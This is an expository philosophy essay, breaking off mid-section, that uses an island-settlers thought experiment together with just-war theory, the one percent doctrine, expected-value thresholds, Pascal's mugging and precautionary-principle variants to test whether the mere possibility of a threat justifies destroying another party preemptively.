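# Whether precaution can justify eliminating a possible threat without evidence of hostility

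## The argument and its terms

A precautionary argument for striking first holds that one may destroy another party now because of what it might do, without any evidence that it means to attack. Moral philosophers discuss such arguments under self-defence and just war theory, which concerns when war is permissible, lawyers under the rules on the first use of force, and strategists under preventive war. Speculation about extraterrestrial life includes a version called the "dark forest", in which civilizations destroy one another on discovery. The question is also current. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) classed that year's American and Israeli attack on Iran as a preventive war of choice.

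Suppose Agent A is a settlement of three hundred people on a remote island, and its scouts find a ship anchored off the far shore. The people on the ship are party B, and their guns could destroy the settlement and kill everyone in it in an afternoon. They have done nothing to A, though they may have seen smoke from its fires. The two groups share no language, and the ship will have moved before anyone can learn one. Tonight the ship is in shallow water and its crew is asleep, so six people with pitch and torches could burn it. After the next high tide, A may never be able to get near it again.

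The case for burning the ship has five premises:

1. B could inflict a catastrophic and irreversible loss on A.
2. A cannot rule out that B will do so.
3. A cannot learn B's intentions in time.
4. A can eliminate B now and may be unable to later.
5. When a loss would be catastrophic and irreversible, its possibility alone is reason enough to prevent it by any available means.

Conclusion: A may eliminate B.

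Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims about A's position, and the scouts could be wrong about any of them. Premise 5 is a principle, which scouting could not confirm, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Under this principle, possibility "alone" is enough, so A need not estimate how likely the attack is. A may also use "any available means", so it need not consider whether something milder than fire would work.

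The argument assumes that A doesn't know B's intentions and fears losing the chance to act. These assumptions are meant to answer the obvious objection that A should wait and find out. A closing window is a period in which A can still eliminate B, and after which it no longer can. A knows only that the window may close, so the argument depends on two possibilities, that B might attack and that by then A might be unable to stop it.

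People in power have come close to reasoning this way. In PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind read out his account of how Dick Cheney, then the American vice president, responded to a briefing about Pakistani scientists and al-Qaida. Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping the group towards a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". Even this is weaker than premise 5, because Cheney had a probability, however low, and suspected particular people of doing a particular thing, whereas the settlers have no probability and no such suspicion.

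The reasoning is worth setting out step by step because A knows so little. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Sven Ove Hansson examined appeals to the mere possibility of good or bad developments in the debate over nanotechnology. He argued that specific knowledge can settle less in such debates, so more depends on the structure and validity of the arguments.

### Preemption, prevention and elimination

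Preemption is striking first against an attack that evidence shows to be under way or about to begin. If a man in a bar draws back his fist and you shove him before he can swing, you have preempted his attack. Steven Lee draws the same parallel between persons and states in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, where he says that an individual's right of self-defence extends to force against an attack that has started, even if no blow has landed. During the Cold War, according to the strategist Colin Gray (2007) in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, both superpowers planned to launch their nuclear forces on unambiguous warning of an attack. Gray distinguishes preemption by the fact that the enemy has already decided on war, which leaves only the choice of whether to strike before the attack arrives or after it.

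Prevention is striking first against an attack that might come later, when A knows of none in preparation. In the bar, it would mean breaking a man's arm while he sits quietly at his table, because you expect him to attack you some day. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, defines preventive war as an attack meant to disarm an adversary before it can launch one. Gray more bluntly calls it "shooting on suspicion". Official language has blurred preemption and prevention. The 2002 US National Security Strategy announced a policy of "preemption" that, as both Shue and Gray point out, was in fact one of prevention.

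Burning the ship would be prevention, but based on unusually little evidence. Gray calls wars that states fight "just in case" precautionary wars, which he treats as preventive wars without noteworthy evidence of either ill intent or dangerous capabilities. He thinks a Syrian campaign would have been precautionary if American forces had gone on from Baghdad to Damascus in 2003. The settlers have a slightly better case because they have seen the guns, but they have no evidence about the crew's intentions, which matches Gray's description.

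Elimination means destroying B or disabling it permanently. Someone who fears a neighbour's dog can put up a fence, ask the neighbour to muzzle it, or carry a stick, whereas poisoning the dog would be elimination. Similarly, states can watch, deter, contain or temporarily restrain each other, and even a preventive strike need not destroy or permanently disable its target. Gray, who defends preventive war as occasionally necessary, prefers a raid to an invasion and occupation. The settlers could post lookouts, move inland or try to damage the ship's rudder. These measures might all fail, but A reaches a conclusion about elimination, the most extreme measure, without comparing it with the others.

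### Mere possibility and evidence of hostility

A mere possibility is a harm that A cannot rule out but has no specific evidence for. For example, every oncoming driver on a two-lane road could kill you by turning the wheel a few degrees. You cannot question these drivers and usually know nothing about the one approaching, but you do know that drivers in general rarely do this. A may have no comparable experience of ships like B's, which would give it less basis than you have for judging the risk. A mere possibility may still be likely, because the term describes only A's evidence.

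Evidence of hostility is an observation that is more likely if B intends to attack than if it does not. If a car is still behind you after five pointless turns through side streets, you have evidence that it is following you, though not proof, since a stranger would hardly ever take that route but the driver may be lost. A car behind you on a motorway is not evidence, because motorways are full of cars going the same way. On the island, the ship's guns are weak evidence of hostility if every ship in those waters carries guns for fear of pirates. A party from the ship creeping up at night to measure the settlement's walls would be much stronger evidence.

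These definitions bear on the two parts of a threat, capability (what B could do to A) and intention (what B means to do). Gray describes threats as guesses about capabilities "times political intentions". The multiplication is figurative, but it conveys that a threat requires both parts. A powerful party with no wish to harm A poses no threat, and neither does a party that hates A but can do nothing about it. A has a fair estimate of B's capability but none of B's intention. The argument substitutes the possibility that B is hostile for the missing estimate, and otherwise relies on B's capability.

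Gray adds that capabilities can be predicted with some confidence, but intentions can change overnight. Even if an interpreter turned up and the crew convinced the settlers of their goodwill, the crew could change their minds next year, or a new captain could take over. A would know B's present intentions but still could not rule out an attack. Read strictly, premise 2 is therefore true of nearly any party that could seriously harm A, including A's friends, so it does little to distinguish B as dangerous.

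Predictions about intention also have a poor record, at least in the cases that Gray cites. In the early 1990s, a fashionable theory in the United States held that Japan would be the next great enemy. Within a decade, the fear had shifted to China and violent Islamic fundamentalism. These examples suggest that a prediction of hostility can seem convincing for a while on little evidence, though they do not prove that A would be wrong about B. Gray also observes that after a successful preventive strike against a threat that was still immature, nobody will ever know whether the war was prudent or unnecessary.

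### Three questions in the word "justified"

Someone who asks whether A is justified in burning the ship may be asking whether doing so is prudent, morally permissible, or lawful, and these questions can have different answers.

Prudence concerns A's own interests. A thief who kills the only witness may have acted prudently if he cares only about staying out of prison, but that doesn't settle whether he did wrong. Shue considers only the prudence of the Bush administration's policy when he asks whether it leaves the United States facing a safer or more dangerous world. A state could answer that question confidently and still not know whether it had any right to act.

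Moral permissibility concerns everyone the strike affects. Lee further divides the moral question into rights and consequences. On rights, he compares preventive war with punishing or detaining a person for something others expect him to do. On consequences, he counts the suffering of both belligerents and the effects on other states. He holds that good consequences can outweigh an objection from rights only when the advantage is great. If Lee is right, burning the ship could still be wrong even if it would save more lives than it took.

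Lawfulness depends on the rules that bind A, which may be stricter or looser than morality. The rules that bind states are disputed. Gray calls preventive action "legal, or legal enough", but concedes that his reading would leave no legal constraint on a state's resort to force. Deen Chatterjee, in *The Ethics of Preventive War*, gives the more usual account, that a state may not wage preventive war on its own authority but the United Nations Security Council may authorize one. The settlers, or two civilizations with no common institutions, may have no law to consult.

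The philosopher Michael Blake, whose view Chatterjee summarizes, accepts that a serious threat can make a preventive war morally justifiable. Yet he thinks a law against waging one unilaterally may still be defensible, because it makes states present their evidence to an impartial international community. A state that acted alone could therefore break a justified law even if it had a sound moral case for war.

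The five-premise argument is easy to accept if one overlooks these differences. "Reason enough" in premise 5 sounds like a remark about prudence, since anyone facing ruin has reason to avoid it, while "may" in the conclusion sounds like moral permission. If the argument shifts from one sense to the other, the conclusion does not follow, even if each line is plausible on its own. A defender has to use one sense throughout, and the choice determines what defence premise 5 needs. If it is a claim about prudence, the defender has to defend it against other rules for choosing under uncertainty. If it is a moral claim, the defender has to explain why the danger A faces settles what A may do to B.

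### What the argument leaves unstated

Four assumptions do not appear among the premises, although the conclusion needs them.

The argument depends on the strike working, but that A "can" eliminate B might mean only that it has a chance of doing so. If a sentry wakes, or rain puts out the torches, A will have given a heavily armed crew their first reason to attack it. Gray, who does not oppose preventive war, calls it a gamble and asks for a high probability of military success. He notes that the attacker starts with the advantage of the initiative but loses it quickly if the enemy has time to recover and hit back.

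The argument requires that B not reason as A does. If A can eliminate B tonight, A can inflict a catastrophic and irreversible loss on B. If B's crew have noticed the smoke, they can follow the same five steps with the letters swapped and conclude that they may shell the settlement. Shue distinguishes between rivals who adjust to what they expect from others and those who would attack regardless. He allows that a policy of striking first gives no new motive to a rival bent on killing A whatever A does. With the other kind of rival, it can create the danger that A fears. The settlers know nothing of B's intentions, so they cannot tell which kind they have found.

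The argument also requires that nobody else react. The ship came from somewhere, and its owners may send others to look for it. Shue warns against assuming that each enemy killed leaves one fewer to fear. In Vietnam the Pentagon kept counting dead Vietcong while the number still fighting went up. He does not claim to know whether terrorists behave the same way, only that he has seen no evidence that they don't. Lee is more concerned with onlookers than with avengers. In his view, one state's preventive war makes the next one easier, because breaking a norm attracts less condemnation once someone else has broken it, and because later aggressors can cite the earlier war as an excuse. If there were a second settlement on the island, it would have seen the ship burn and learned how A treats strangers with guns.

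Finally, B must have no claim against being killed that is strong enough to forbid A from acting. The principle in premise 5 refers to a catastrophic and irreversible loss without specifying whose, and burning the ship would inflict such a loss on the crew. If the principle applies to everyone, it gives B as much reason to stop A as it gives A to stop B. A version that protected only A would need a justification. Chatterjee reports that the philosopher Jeff McMahan raises the corresponding difficulty for preventive war between states, because such a war generally means attacking soldiers who may have done nothing to make themselves liable, that is, to lose their right not to be harmed in another's defence. It may then involve intentionally killing innocent people on a large scale. For all A knows, everyone asleep on the ship is innocent in this sense.

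## How probable an attack must be before striking pays

If A cannot rule out an attack, the chance of one is above zero. A needs to know how high that chance must be before burning the ship is the prudent choice. Decision theorists would usually tell A to choose whichever act has the smaller expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a farmer with a one-in-ten chance of losing fifty sheep has an expected loss of five sheep.

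### The strike threshold

Suppose that B will attack with probability p if A leaves it alone, and that A would lose L in an attack. A's expected loss from waiting is then pL.

A loses something by striking even if the strike succeeds. The operation itself causes a loss of c, which might include the lives of one or two of the torch-bearers. B suffers a loss of H, and A counts some fraction w of it, where w is 0 if A cares nothing for B and 1 if A cares about B's people as much as its own. There is also a chance f that the crew wake and turn their guns on the settlement, in which case the strike fails and A suffers the loss L. The expected loss from striking is therefore c + wH + fL.

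Striking is the better bet when pL is greater than this sum. Dividing both sides by L gives

p > f + (c + wH)/L

The right-hand side is the strike threshold, the probability of attack above which striking first has the smaller expected loss.

For example, if L is 100, c is 2, f is 0.05 and B would lose 100, the threshold depends on how much weight A gives B's loss. If A gives it no weight, the threshold is 0.05 + 2/100, or 7%. If A gives it a tenth of the weight of its own loss, the threshold rises to 0.05 + 12/100, or 17%. If A gives it full weight, the threshold is 107%, which no probability can reach, because A would be accepting a sure loss of 102 to avoid a loss of at most 100.

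The last result would forbid A to strike even a party that was certain to attack. Most people would reject that because they think an attacker's death counts for less than a victim's. Whether B has done anything to justify counting its deaths for less is a separate moral question. A strike can sometimes pass the test even when B's deaths count in full. If forty people sleep on the ship, three hundred live in the settlement, and A expects to lose one torch-bearer, the threshold is 0.05 + 41/300, or about 19%.

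The American judge Richard Posner (2004) defended this way of thinking in *Preventive War*, after the invasion of Iraq. He argued that a rational decision to go to war compares the costs and benefits "to the nation", which in effect sets w at zero. He accepted that the probability of attack is always below one in a preventive war, since the would-be attacker might have changed his mind, but he did not find this objection compelling.

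Posner's worked example became notorious when the sociologist Kieran Healy (2004) quoted and mocked it in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold*. In the example, an adversary has a 0.5 chance of attacking once it has finished arming, and the attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected cost is 50. Spending 15 on defence would reduce the expected cost to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike would cost 5 and eliminate the danger. Since 5 is less than 35, Posner concluded that the war was justified on grounds of cost.

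The strike wins easily because Posner assumed it could not fail and left out the adversary's losses. If it had a 40% chance of failing and bringing the loss of 100, its expected loss would be 45, which is less than the 50 from doing nothing but more than the 35 with the defences. Passing the strike threshold therefore shows only that striking is better than leaving B alone. A also has to compare striking with the lookouts, the move inland and its other options.

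Healy complained that the supposed numbers weren't connected to any actual war, which would require such things as the probability that Saddam Hussein had the weapons and could deliver them. Chris Bertram, commenting under Healy's post, objected to counting only the harm to one's own nation. He pointed out that this standard would allow a nation of fanatics who cared little for their own survival to justify a nuclear war.

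Even a sincere A is likely to misjudge the numbers in a way that favours striking. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2004) in *Consequentialism for beginners*, argued that people tend to overestimate the malice of those unlike themselves and to ignore the likelihood that their own plans will fail. The first mistake makes p too high and the second makes f too low. Suppose A estimates p at 20% and f at 5%, which puts p just above the threshold of 17%. If the true figures are 13% and 10%, the threshold is 22% and p is well below it.

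Quiggin concluded that people should keep to rules that discourage war even when a calculation recommends one. Eve Garrard replied under his post that people are just as prone to misjudge a decision not to fight, citing the world's inaction in Rwanda and Darfur. She is right that overconfidence can spoil any plan, including a plan to wait. But an exaggerated fear of B pushes A only toward striking.

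A can benefit from striking without proof that an attack is coming, since thresholds of 7% and 17% are both far below certainty. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models power shifts between states and finds that a state may strike preventively without conclusive evidence that its adversary is arming. In that model, however, the state has a reason for suspicion, because it knows that an adversary able to arm undetected may be tempted to do so and present it with an accomplished fact. The settlers have no similar account of what the crew would gain by attacking them.

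### What an enormous stake changes

Premise 5 treats the possibility of a catastrophic loss as reason enough to act, which amounts to setting the strike threshold at zero. Its defender could appeal to the formula, in which the threshold falls as L grows because c and wH become small beside it. But with c at 2, H at 100 and w at 0.1, the threshold falls only from 17% when L is 100 to 6.2% when L is 1,000 and just above 5% when L is a million.

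However, the required probability never falls below 5%, because f does not shrink as L grows. A larger L makes B's attack worse, but it makes a failed strike worse by the same proportion. When L is enormous, the other losses hardly matter, and A should choose the act that leaves it less likely to suffer L. If the strike has a 5% chance of bringing the catastrophe, A should strike only if the chance that B would bring it unprovoked is higher than 5%. The mere possibility of an attack gives A no reason to think the chance is that high.

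This result depends on the assumption that a failed strike always brings L, even from a crew who had meant no harm. Suppose instead that a failed strike leaves B exactly as likely to attack as before, perhaps because nobody on the ship notices the wet torches. The expected loss from striking is then c + wH + fpL, and the threshold does fall to zero as L grows, so striking is worthwhile against any chance of attack if the possible loss is large enough.

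Most attempts to destroy an armed party are not like that. If a failed strike raises the chance of attack to q, the threshold falls towards f times q. With f at 5% and q at 50%, A would need p to be above 2.5%. Anyone defending premise 5 therefore has to show that the strike is nearly certain to work or that B would overlook a failed one. They must also account for every other way the strike could lead to the same catastrophe, including other ships coming to look for the missing one.

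The calculation also held H fixed while L grew. This is reasonable when A is much larger than B, but two settlements or civilizations of similar size have about the same amount to lose. If H equals L, the threshold never falls below f + w, however large the stakes. With f at 5% and w at 0.1, that is 15%. A could get a lower figure by counting all its own future generations and only B's present members, but it would need a reason for treating the two differently.

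### The one percent doctrine

Cheney's remark about the Pakistani scientists, which Ron Suskind reported in 2006, has become the best-known case of a government proposing to act on a very low probability. As Suskind read it out on PBS, Cheney added that the matter was "not about our analysis, or finding a preponderance of evidence" but about the response. Suskind took this to separate analysis from action, which American foreign policy had largely kept together. *Doctrinal Errors*, published by The American Prospect, also includes the charge that the doctrine made "mere suspicion" the official standard. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Suskind also described Cheney applying the same reasoning to the possibility of Saddam Hussein developing a nuclear weapon.

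Treating a 1% chance as a certainty means replacing p with 1. In the example where B counts for nothing, waiting at a true probability of 1% has an expected loss of 1, while striking has an expected loss of 7. Someone who follows the doctrine compares 7 with 100 instead, and strikes. For 1% to be the correct threshold, f and c/L could add up to no more than 1%. If a strike had a 2% chance of failing and bringing on the catastrophe, it would be worse than waiting at a true probability of 1%, even if c were zero.

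The doctrine looks worse as a policy than as a response to a single briefing. Suppose a hundred settlements like A's each have a ship anchored offshore, and one of the crews is hostile. If every settlement waits, one will be lost. If every settlement strikes and one strike in twenty fails, about five will be lost, and the settlers will destroy 99 harmless crews for each hostile one.

A higher threshold reduces the number of harmless parties A destroys for each hostile one, but not to zero. At a probability of 7%, the number is about thirteen, and at 17% it is about five. These strikes could still minimize A's expected losses, because the deaths of harmless parties enter the formula only through w.

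The mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006), in *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine*, applied the rule to everyday life. Under the rule, a young man who receives a hard stare in a bar may shoot first if he thinks there is a 1% chance that the other man will shoot him. A doctor may order chemotherapy for a patient with a sore throat and months of fatigue on a 1% suspicion of cancer. Paulos thought the rule especially frightening in international conflicts, because somebody will judge that a huge number of threats meet the standard and because military action is terrible and irrevocable. But he accepted that a probability below 1% can justify some actions, such as vaccinating people against rare diseases. A vaccination costs little and rarely harms anyone, so it can be justified at a much lower probability than burning a ship full of people.

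Cheney was right that a small probability can matter a great deal. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) calculated that a 1% annual chance of an attack killing 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. They would add a premium because people seem to mind a single mass disaster more than the same number of separate deaths. But they wanted governments to weigh the reduction in this risk, and any side benefits, against the costs of the response and the new risks it creates. A policy designed to miss fewer real attacks will generally start more needless wars. They classed the Iraq war as a serious false positive, meaning action against a threat that turned out not to exist. They allowed that even a low probability of Iraqi weapons might have justified going to war if the expected costs and dangers had been small, but they doubted that anyone had done this analysis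 carefully.

Reviewing Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books, Jeremy Waldron wrote that few of the officials who sincerely feared Iraqi weapons would have put the chance that they existed as low as 1%. He imagined them saying one in three or one in five. Either figure is above most of the thresholds worked out here, but those thresholds are for p, the probability of an attack. If the chance that Iraq had such weapons was one in five, and the chance that it would then use them or pass them on was one in ten, p was 2%. Cheney's remark didn't give the probability of an attack either, since it concerned help with building a bomb and left open whether anyone would finish or use it.

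According to Waldron, Sunstein objected that the doctrine takes too little account of the harm the response can do. In one of his examples, given in City Journal, a cargo ship might smuggle a nuclear weapon into the United States, so a strict follower of the doctrine would close the borders, which could cause thousands of deaths by increasing global poverty. Waldron adds that the occupation of Iraq left the United States unable to use armed force in support of the doctrine anywhere else.

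The Bush administration did not treat every 1% threat as a certainty, as the Washington Monthly pointed out when Suskind's book appeared. No government could, because there would be too many such threats. Officials who say that 1% is enough still need some other standard for choosing which of these threats to act on.

### Tiny probabilities of unlimited loss

A defender of premise 5 might drop the 1% figure and appeal to the size of the loss instead. However small the probability, a large enough loss makes the product of the two enormous, and an unlimited loss would outweigh any finite one. Blaise Pascal argued for religious belief this way in the seventeenth century. If God exists, a believer gains an infinite reward, so any chance that God exists makes belief worth a finite sacrifice.

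Finite stakes can produce the same pattern. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined someone who threatens to kill a vast number of people unless you hand over five dollars. Although larger threats are less believable, Yudkowsky worried that a threat can grow faster than its credibility shrinks. Formal versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis a lower starting probability the longer its shortest description is, and very large numbers can have very short descriptions. In the mathematician Donald Knuth's notation, which Yudkowsky uses, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987. Adding one more arrow gives 3^^^3, a tower of threes with that many levels. The extra arrow barely lengthens the description, so the threat's probability falls only slightly, while the number of victims becomes too large to write out.

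Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the case into a dialogue in which a mugger exploits Pascal's commitment to maximizing expected utility. Pascal doubts that the mugger will keep his word, but the mugger can make the exchange look worthwhile just by promising a larger reward. Healy's *Invading the Moon* (2004) discusses a parody that applies the same reasoning to preventive war. A satirist writing as the Medium Lobster multiplied the loss of all life on Earth by a minuscule chance that moon men would invade, and concluded that humanity must "preventively annihilate the moon".

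A principle that avoids such conclusions is hard to find, even if they seem absurd. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any certain but modest good, it ranks a tiny probability of some sufficiently enormous good higher. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* gives the example of a potion that almost certainly kills you but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you a happy life of a trillion years. The expected result is a thousand years of life, so a fanatic would drink it.

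The main argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps and works for losses as well as gains. Suppose A would burn the ship to prevent a certain loss of 300 lives. It should surely also burn it to prevent a 99% chance of losing 3,000. Each further step multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the loss by ten. No single step seems to give A a reason to stop, but after about 1,375 steps A is burning the ship over a one-in-a-million chance. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories that accept every step reckless and theories that reject some step timid. A timid theory must at some point let a slight fall in probability outweigh any increase in the stakes.

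Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, describes further problems with rejecting fanaticism. Someone who rejects it must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or choose based on absurdly small differences in probability. Their rankings may also depend on remote events they cannot affect. For example, if extra value matters less when the world already contains more of it, then how well people lived in ancient Egypt could change which gamble they should take today.

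Ignoring small probabilities also has a more practical drawback. Suppose a state ignores any threat with a probability of one in a thousand or less, and each of its thousand neighbours independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking. The chance that at least one attacks is about 63%, yet the state prepares for none of them. A state that weighs threats by expected value avoids this mistake because it gives every small risk some weight.

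These arguments make it hard to reject expected value merely because it can lead to strange conclusions, but they do not show that A should burn the ship. The settlers could lose three hundred lives, which is catastrophic and irreversible but not unlimited, so premise 1 does not establish the stakes that the appeal requires. Even if A fears the end of all life, a fanatical theory requires A to weigh every tiny chance of an enormous loss, including the chances that the strike creates.

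Burning the ship could itself lead to catastrophe in many ways. Its owners might be powerful and vengeful enough to destroy everyone on the island. A physician on board might know how to stop a plague that will otherwise kill the settlers' descendants. Some third party might leave peaceful strangers alone but exterminate those who attack first. A cannot rule out any of these, and mere possibility was supposed to be enough to justify burning the ship. Pascal's wager faces the same objection, because a different god might reward doubters and punish those who believed for the sake of the reward.

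If the losses are infinite, waiting and striking both have infinite expected losses, so multiplying probabilities by losses no longer ranks them. Beckstead and Thomas describe reckless theories as "infinity-obsessed" because they rank any chance of an infinite payoff above any certain finite payoff. That ranking cannot settle a choice between two acts that both carry a chance of an infinite outcome. If the losses are enormous but finite, the choice depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities. For example, A should wait if it puts the chance of the worst outcome at one in a billion if it waits and two in a billion if it strikes, and it should strike if those numbers are reversed.

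Small errors in the estimates would outweigh such a difference. In Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would protect him from future muggings. The settlers have at least as much reason to doubt their calculations. If they put the probability that an unfamiliar crew will attack at one in a billion, the chance that they have misjudged the problem is far greater than that.

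The defender could reply that the possibilities are not evenly matched, since the settlers have seen the guns but no avenging fleet. That is fair, but it relies on what A has observed about B, not on mere possibility. Quiggin thought the imbalance ran the other way. In *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004), he argued that estimates of a project's outcome leave things out and generally err towards optimism, and that the errors grow when people understand the problem less well. Because the results of a war are especially hard to foresee, he thought that someone proposing one should distrust a favourable estimate of it more than an estimate of the results of waiting. Will Ambrosini objected in a comment that this depends on which course one considers uncertain. Quiggin saw uncertainty in invading Iraq, but President Bush could see it in leaving Saddam Hussein in power. For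 the settlers, both courses end in something they have never seen, and to prefer one they need a reason to think its worst outcome is less likely.

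## What the precautionary principle permits

A defender of premise 5 might reply that these calculations require probabilities, which A does not have. Decision theorists speak of risk when someone can attach probabilities to the possible outcomes, and of uncertainty when they know the outcomes but not how likely each one is. The settlers face uncertainty, and environmental regulators developed the precautionary principle to deal with it. The principle is a family of rules that call for action against serious harm before there is proof that it will occur. Its supporters often cite asbestos, because by the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

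### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the 1992 United Nations *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", it bars states from citing "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one reason for delay but does not require any particular action. On the island, it would stop settlers from opposing either the lookouts or the fire merely because nobody has proved that the crew are hostile. They could still object that the fire would kill forty people and that lookouts might be enough.

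The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, considers such a rule trivial because everyone already follows it. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. He points out that the rule excludes any decision method that requires probabilities, including ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In many cases, people have also cited a lack of proof to argue against regulating something that turned out to be harmful.

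Stronger versions require people to act. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, to define the principle. The *Wingspread Statement*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. SEHN's summary of the meeting, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, says that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness".

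In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak criticizes an even stronger version of the precautionary principle, which demands strong preventive action against any serious harm that nobody can rule out.

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the principle. A damage condition specifies the harm that triggers the rule, a knowledge condition specifies how much one must know about that harm, and a remedy specifies what to do.

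| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage | Full scientific certainty is lacking | Do not postpone cost-effective measures for that reason |
| Wingspread Statement | Harm to health or the environment | Science has not fully established cause and effect | Take precautionary measures |
| Strong version that Buchak criticizes | Serious harm | Nobody can rule it out | Take serious measures |
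| Premise 5 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss | A cannot rule it out | Use any available means |

Premise 5 requires the harm to be very grave, but it requires hardly any knowledge and puts no limit on the remedy. Only the version of the precautionary principle that Buchak criticizes comes close to this premise.

The Wingspread statement would give the settlers little support. It requires an "open, informed and democratic" process that includes potentially affected parties and examines every alternative, including no action. The settlers would therefore have to consult the crew before attacking them with fire. The burden of proof might also fall on the settlers, since they are proposing to act while the crew are only lying at anchor. IATP's *The Precautionary Principle* quotes one participant who summed up the principle as starting from "a reasonable suspicion", which the settlers do not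 have.

The economist Alan Randall defends a version of the principle in which a more potent remedy requires a more serious threat and stronger evidence. He also wants remedies to produce new evidence about the threat, and he accepts weaker evidence for those likely to do so. On this view, posting lookouts would have to meet only a low standard, because they would learn about the crew while protecting the settlement, but burning the ship would have to meet a much higher one.

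### A rule that forbids every option

Sunstein's main objection is that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, because every course of action, including taking precautions, carries some risk of serious harm. On the island, the rule forbids waiting because the crew might attack, and it forbids burning the ship because a sentry might wake or the owners might take revenge.

The case against burning is stronger than the case for it, because A intends the fire to do B catastrophic and irreversible harm, while an attack on A is only possible. A Cato Institute commentary on precaution in defence policy similarly complains that people "exchange an uncertain risk for a sure one". A defender of burning could count only A's losses, but the sentry and the owners would still threaten A.

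Randall replies that Sunstein has attacked an unusual version of the principle, since most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that in the historical cases regulating was rarely as dangerous as failing to regulate. This is a good defence of precaution against asbestos, where investigators could compare the dangers of regulating and not regulating, but it does not help the settlers, who face severe dangers either way and cannot tell which is greater.

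Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. When the worst outcome would be a catastrophe and regulators cannot say how probable it is, he would let them take special measures against it, provided they also consider the costs of those measures and any catastrophes the measures might cause. This could justify expensive action on poor evidence, so it gives A more support than the Rio Declaration does. But A would have to consider how the fire could end in disaster, and premise 5 covers only what B might do.

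Steel answers Sunstein's objection within the principle itself by requiring that no version of it both recommend and recommend against the same precaution. Someone applying the principle first decides which harm to avoid, then looks for the least demanding knowledge condition that meets this requirement.

Suppose the harm is the loss of dozens of lives, and the knowledge condition is that A cannot rule it out. The rule then recommends burning the ship to save the settlers and not burning it to save the crew. To avoid this inconsistency, A has to require more knowledge, such as specific evidence that the harm will follow. The rule now gives A no reason to burn the ship, because no such evidence points to an attack. It still gives A a reason not to, because burning a wooden ship is known to be likely to kill the people asleep inside.

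If the scouts then caught someone from the ship measuring the settlement's walls, the rule could justify a precaution against the crew. Steel would have A choose the least harmful precaution that passes his test. Burning the ship would pass only if the crew's deaths could be left out of the harms counted under the rule, and A would need a moral argument for leaving them out.

### Choosing by the worst case

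Another way to decide without probabilities is maximin, under which A chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This can be extremely cautious. Given a bet that pays 7 or 6 and one that pays 15 or 5, A would have to choose the first, even if the second were 99% likely to pay 15.

Maximin gives A no reason to burn the ship unless the strike cannot fail. The worst outcome of waiting is that everyone in the settlement dies, which is a loss of 100 on the scale used earlier. A successful strike would mean a loss of only 2, but the strike could also fail and provoke the crew into destroying the settlement, which would be at least as bad.

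The argument relied on a possible attack being decisive, however unlikely it was. The same indifference to likelihood makes a tiny chance of failure matter so much, which the defender may rightly find absurd. Maximin would also favour any option with a tolerable worst outcome. If the settlers could get out of reach of the guns by moving inland, and would lose only their houses and a harvest, maximin would favour moving.

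Under a related rule, minimax regret, A compares each possible result with the best it could have achieved in the same circumstances, then chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Hansson contrasted the two rules using the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but it might be unnecessary or useless, and it would harm animals that drink the water. He counted the lake's death as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as 5.

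If the treatment is useless, the loss is 17, which is worse than the 12 from leaving the lake alone, so maximin favors leaving it alone. Minimax regret favors treatment, because needless treatment adds only 5 to the loss, while failing to treat a lake that could have recovered adds 7. Hansson thought leaving the lake alone was the precautionary choice, since treatment could lead to the worse outcome.

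On the island, minimax regret also favours waiting, at least on the earlier figures. If the crew are hostile, waiting could leave A 98 worse off than a successful strike would have. If they are peaceful, a failed strike could provoke them and leave A 102 worse off than leaving them alone. The margin is small, and minimax regret would favour burning the ship if the strike could not fail and A ignored the crew's deaths.

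Maximin is often unreasonable, so Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) limits when it applies. Gardiner draws on conditions that the political philosopher John Rawls suggested for using it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four.

Knowledge of the likelihoods must be impossible to get, or at best extremely insecure. The settlers meet this condition tonight. They would meet it less clearly if they could watch the ship for a month and see whether the crew spent their time fishing or practising with the guns.

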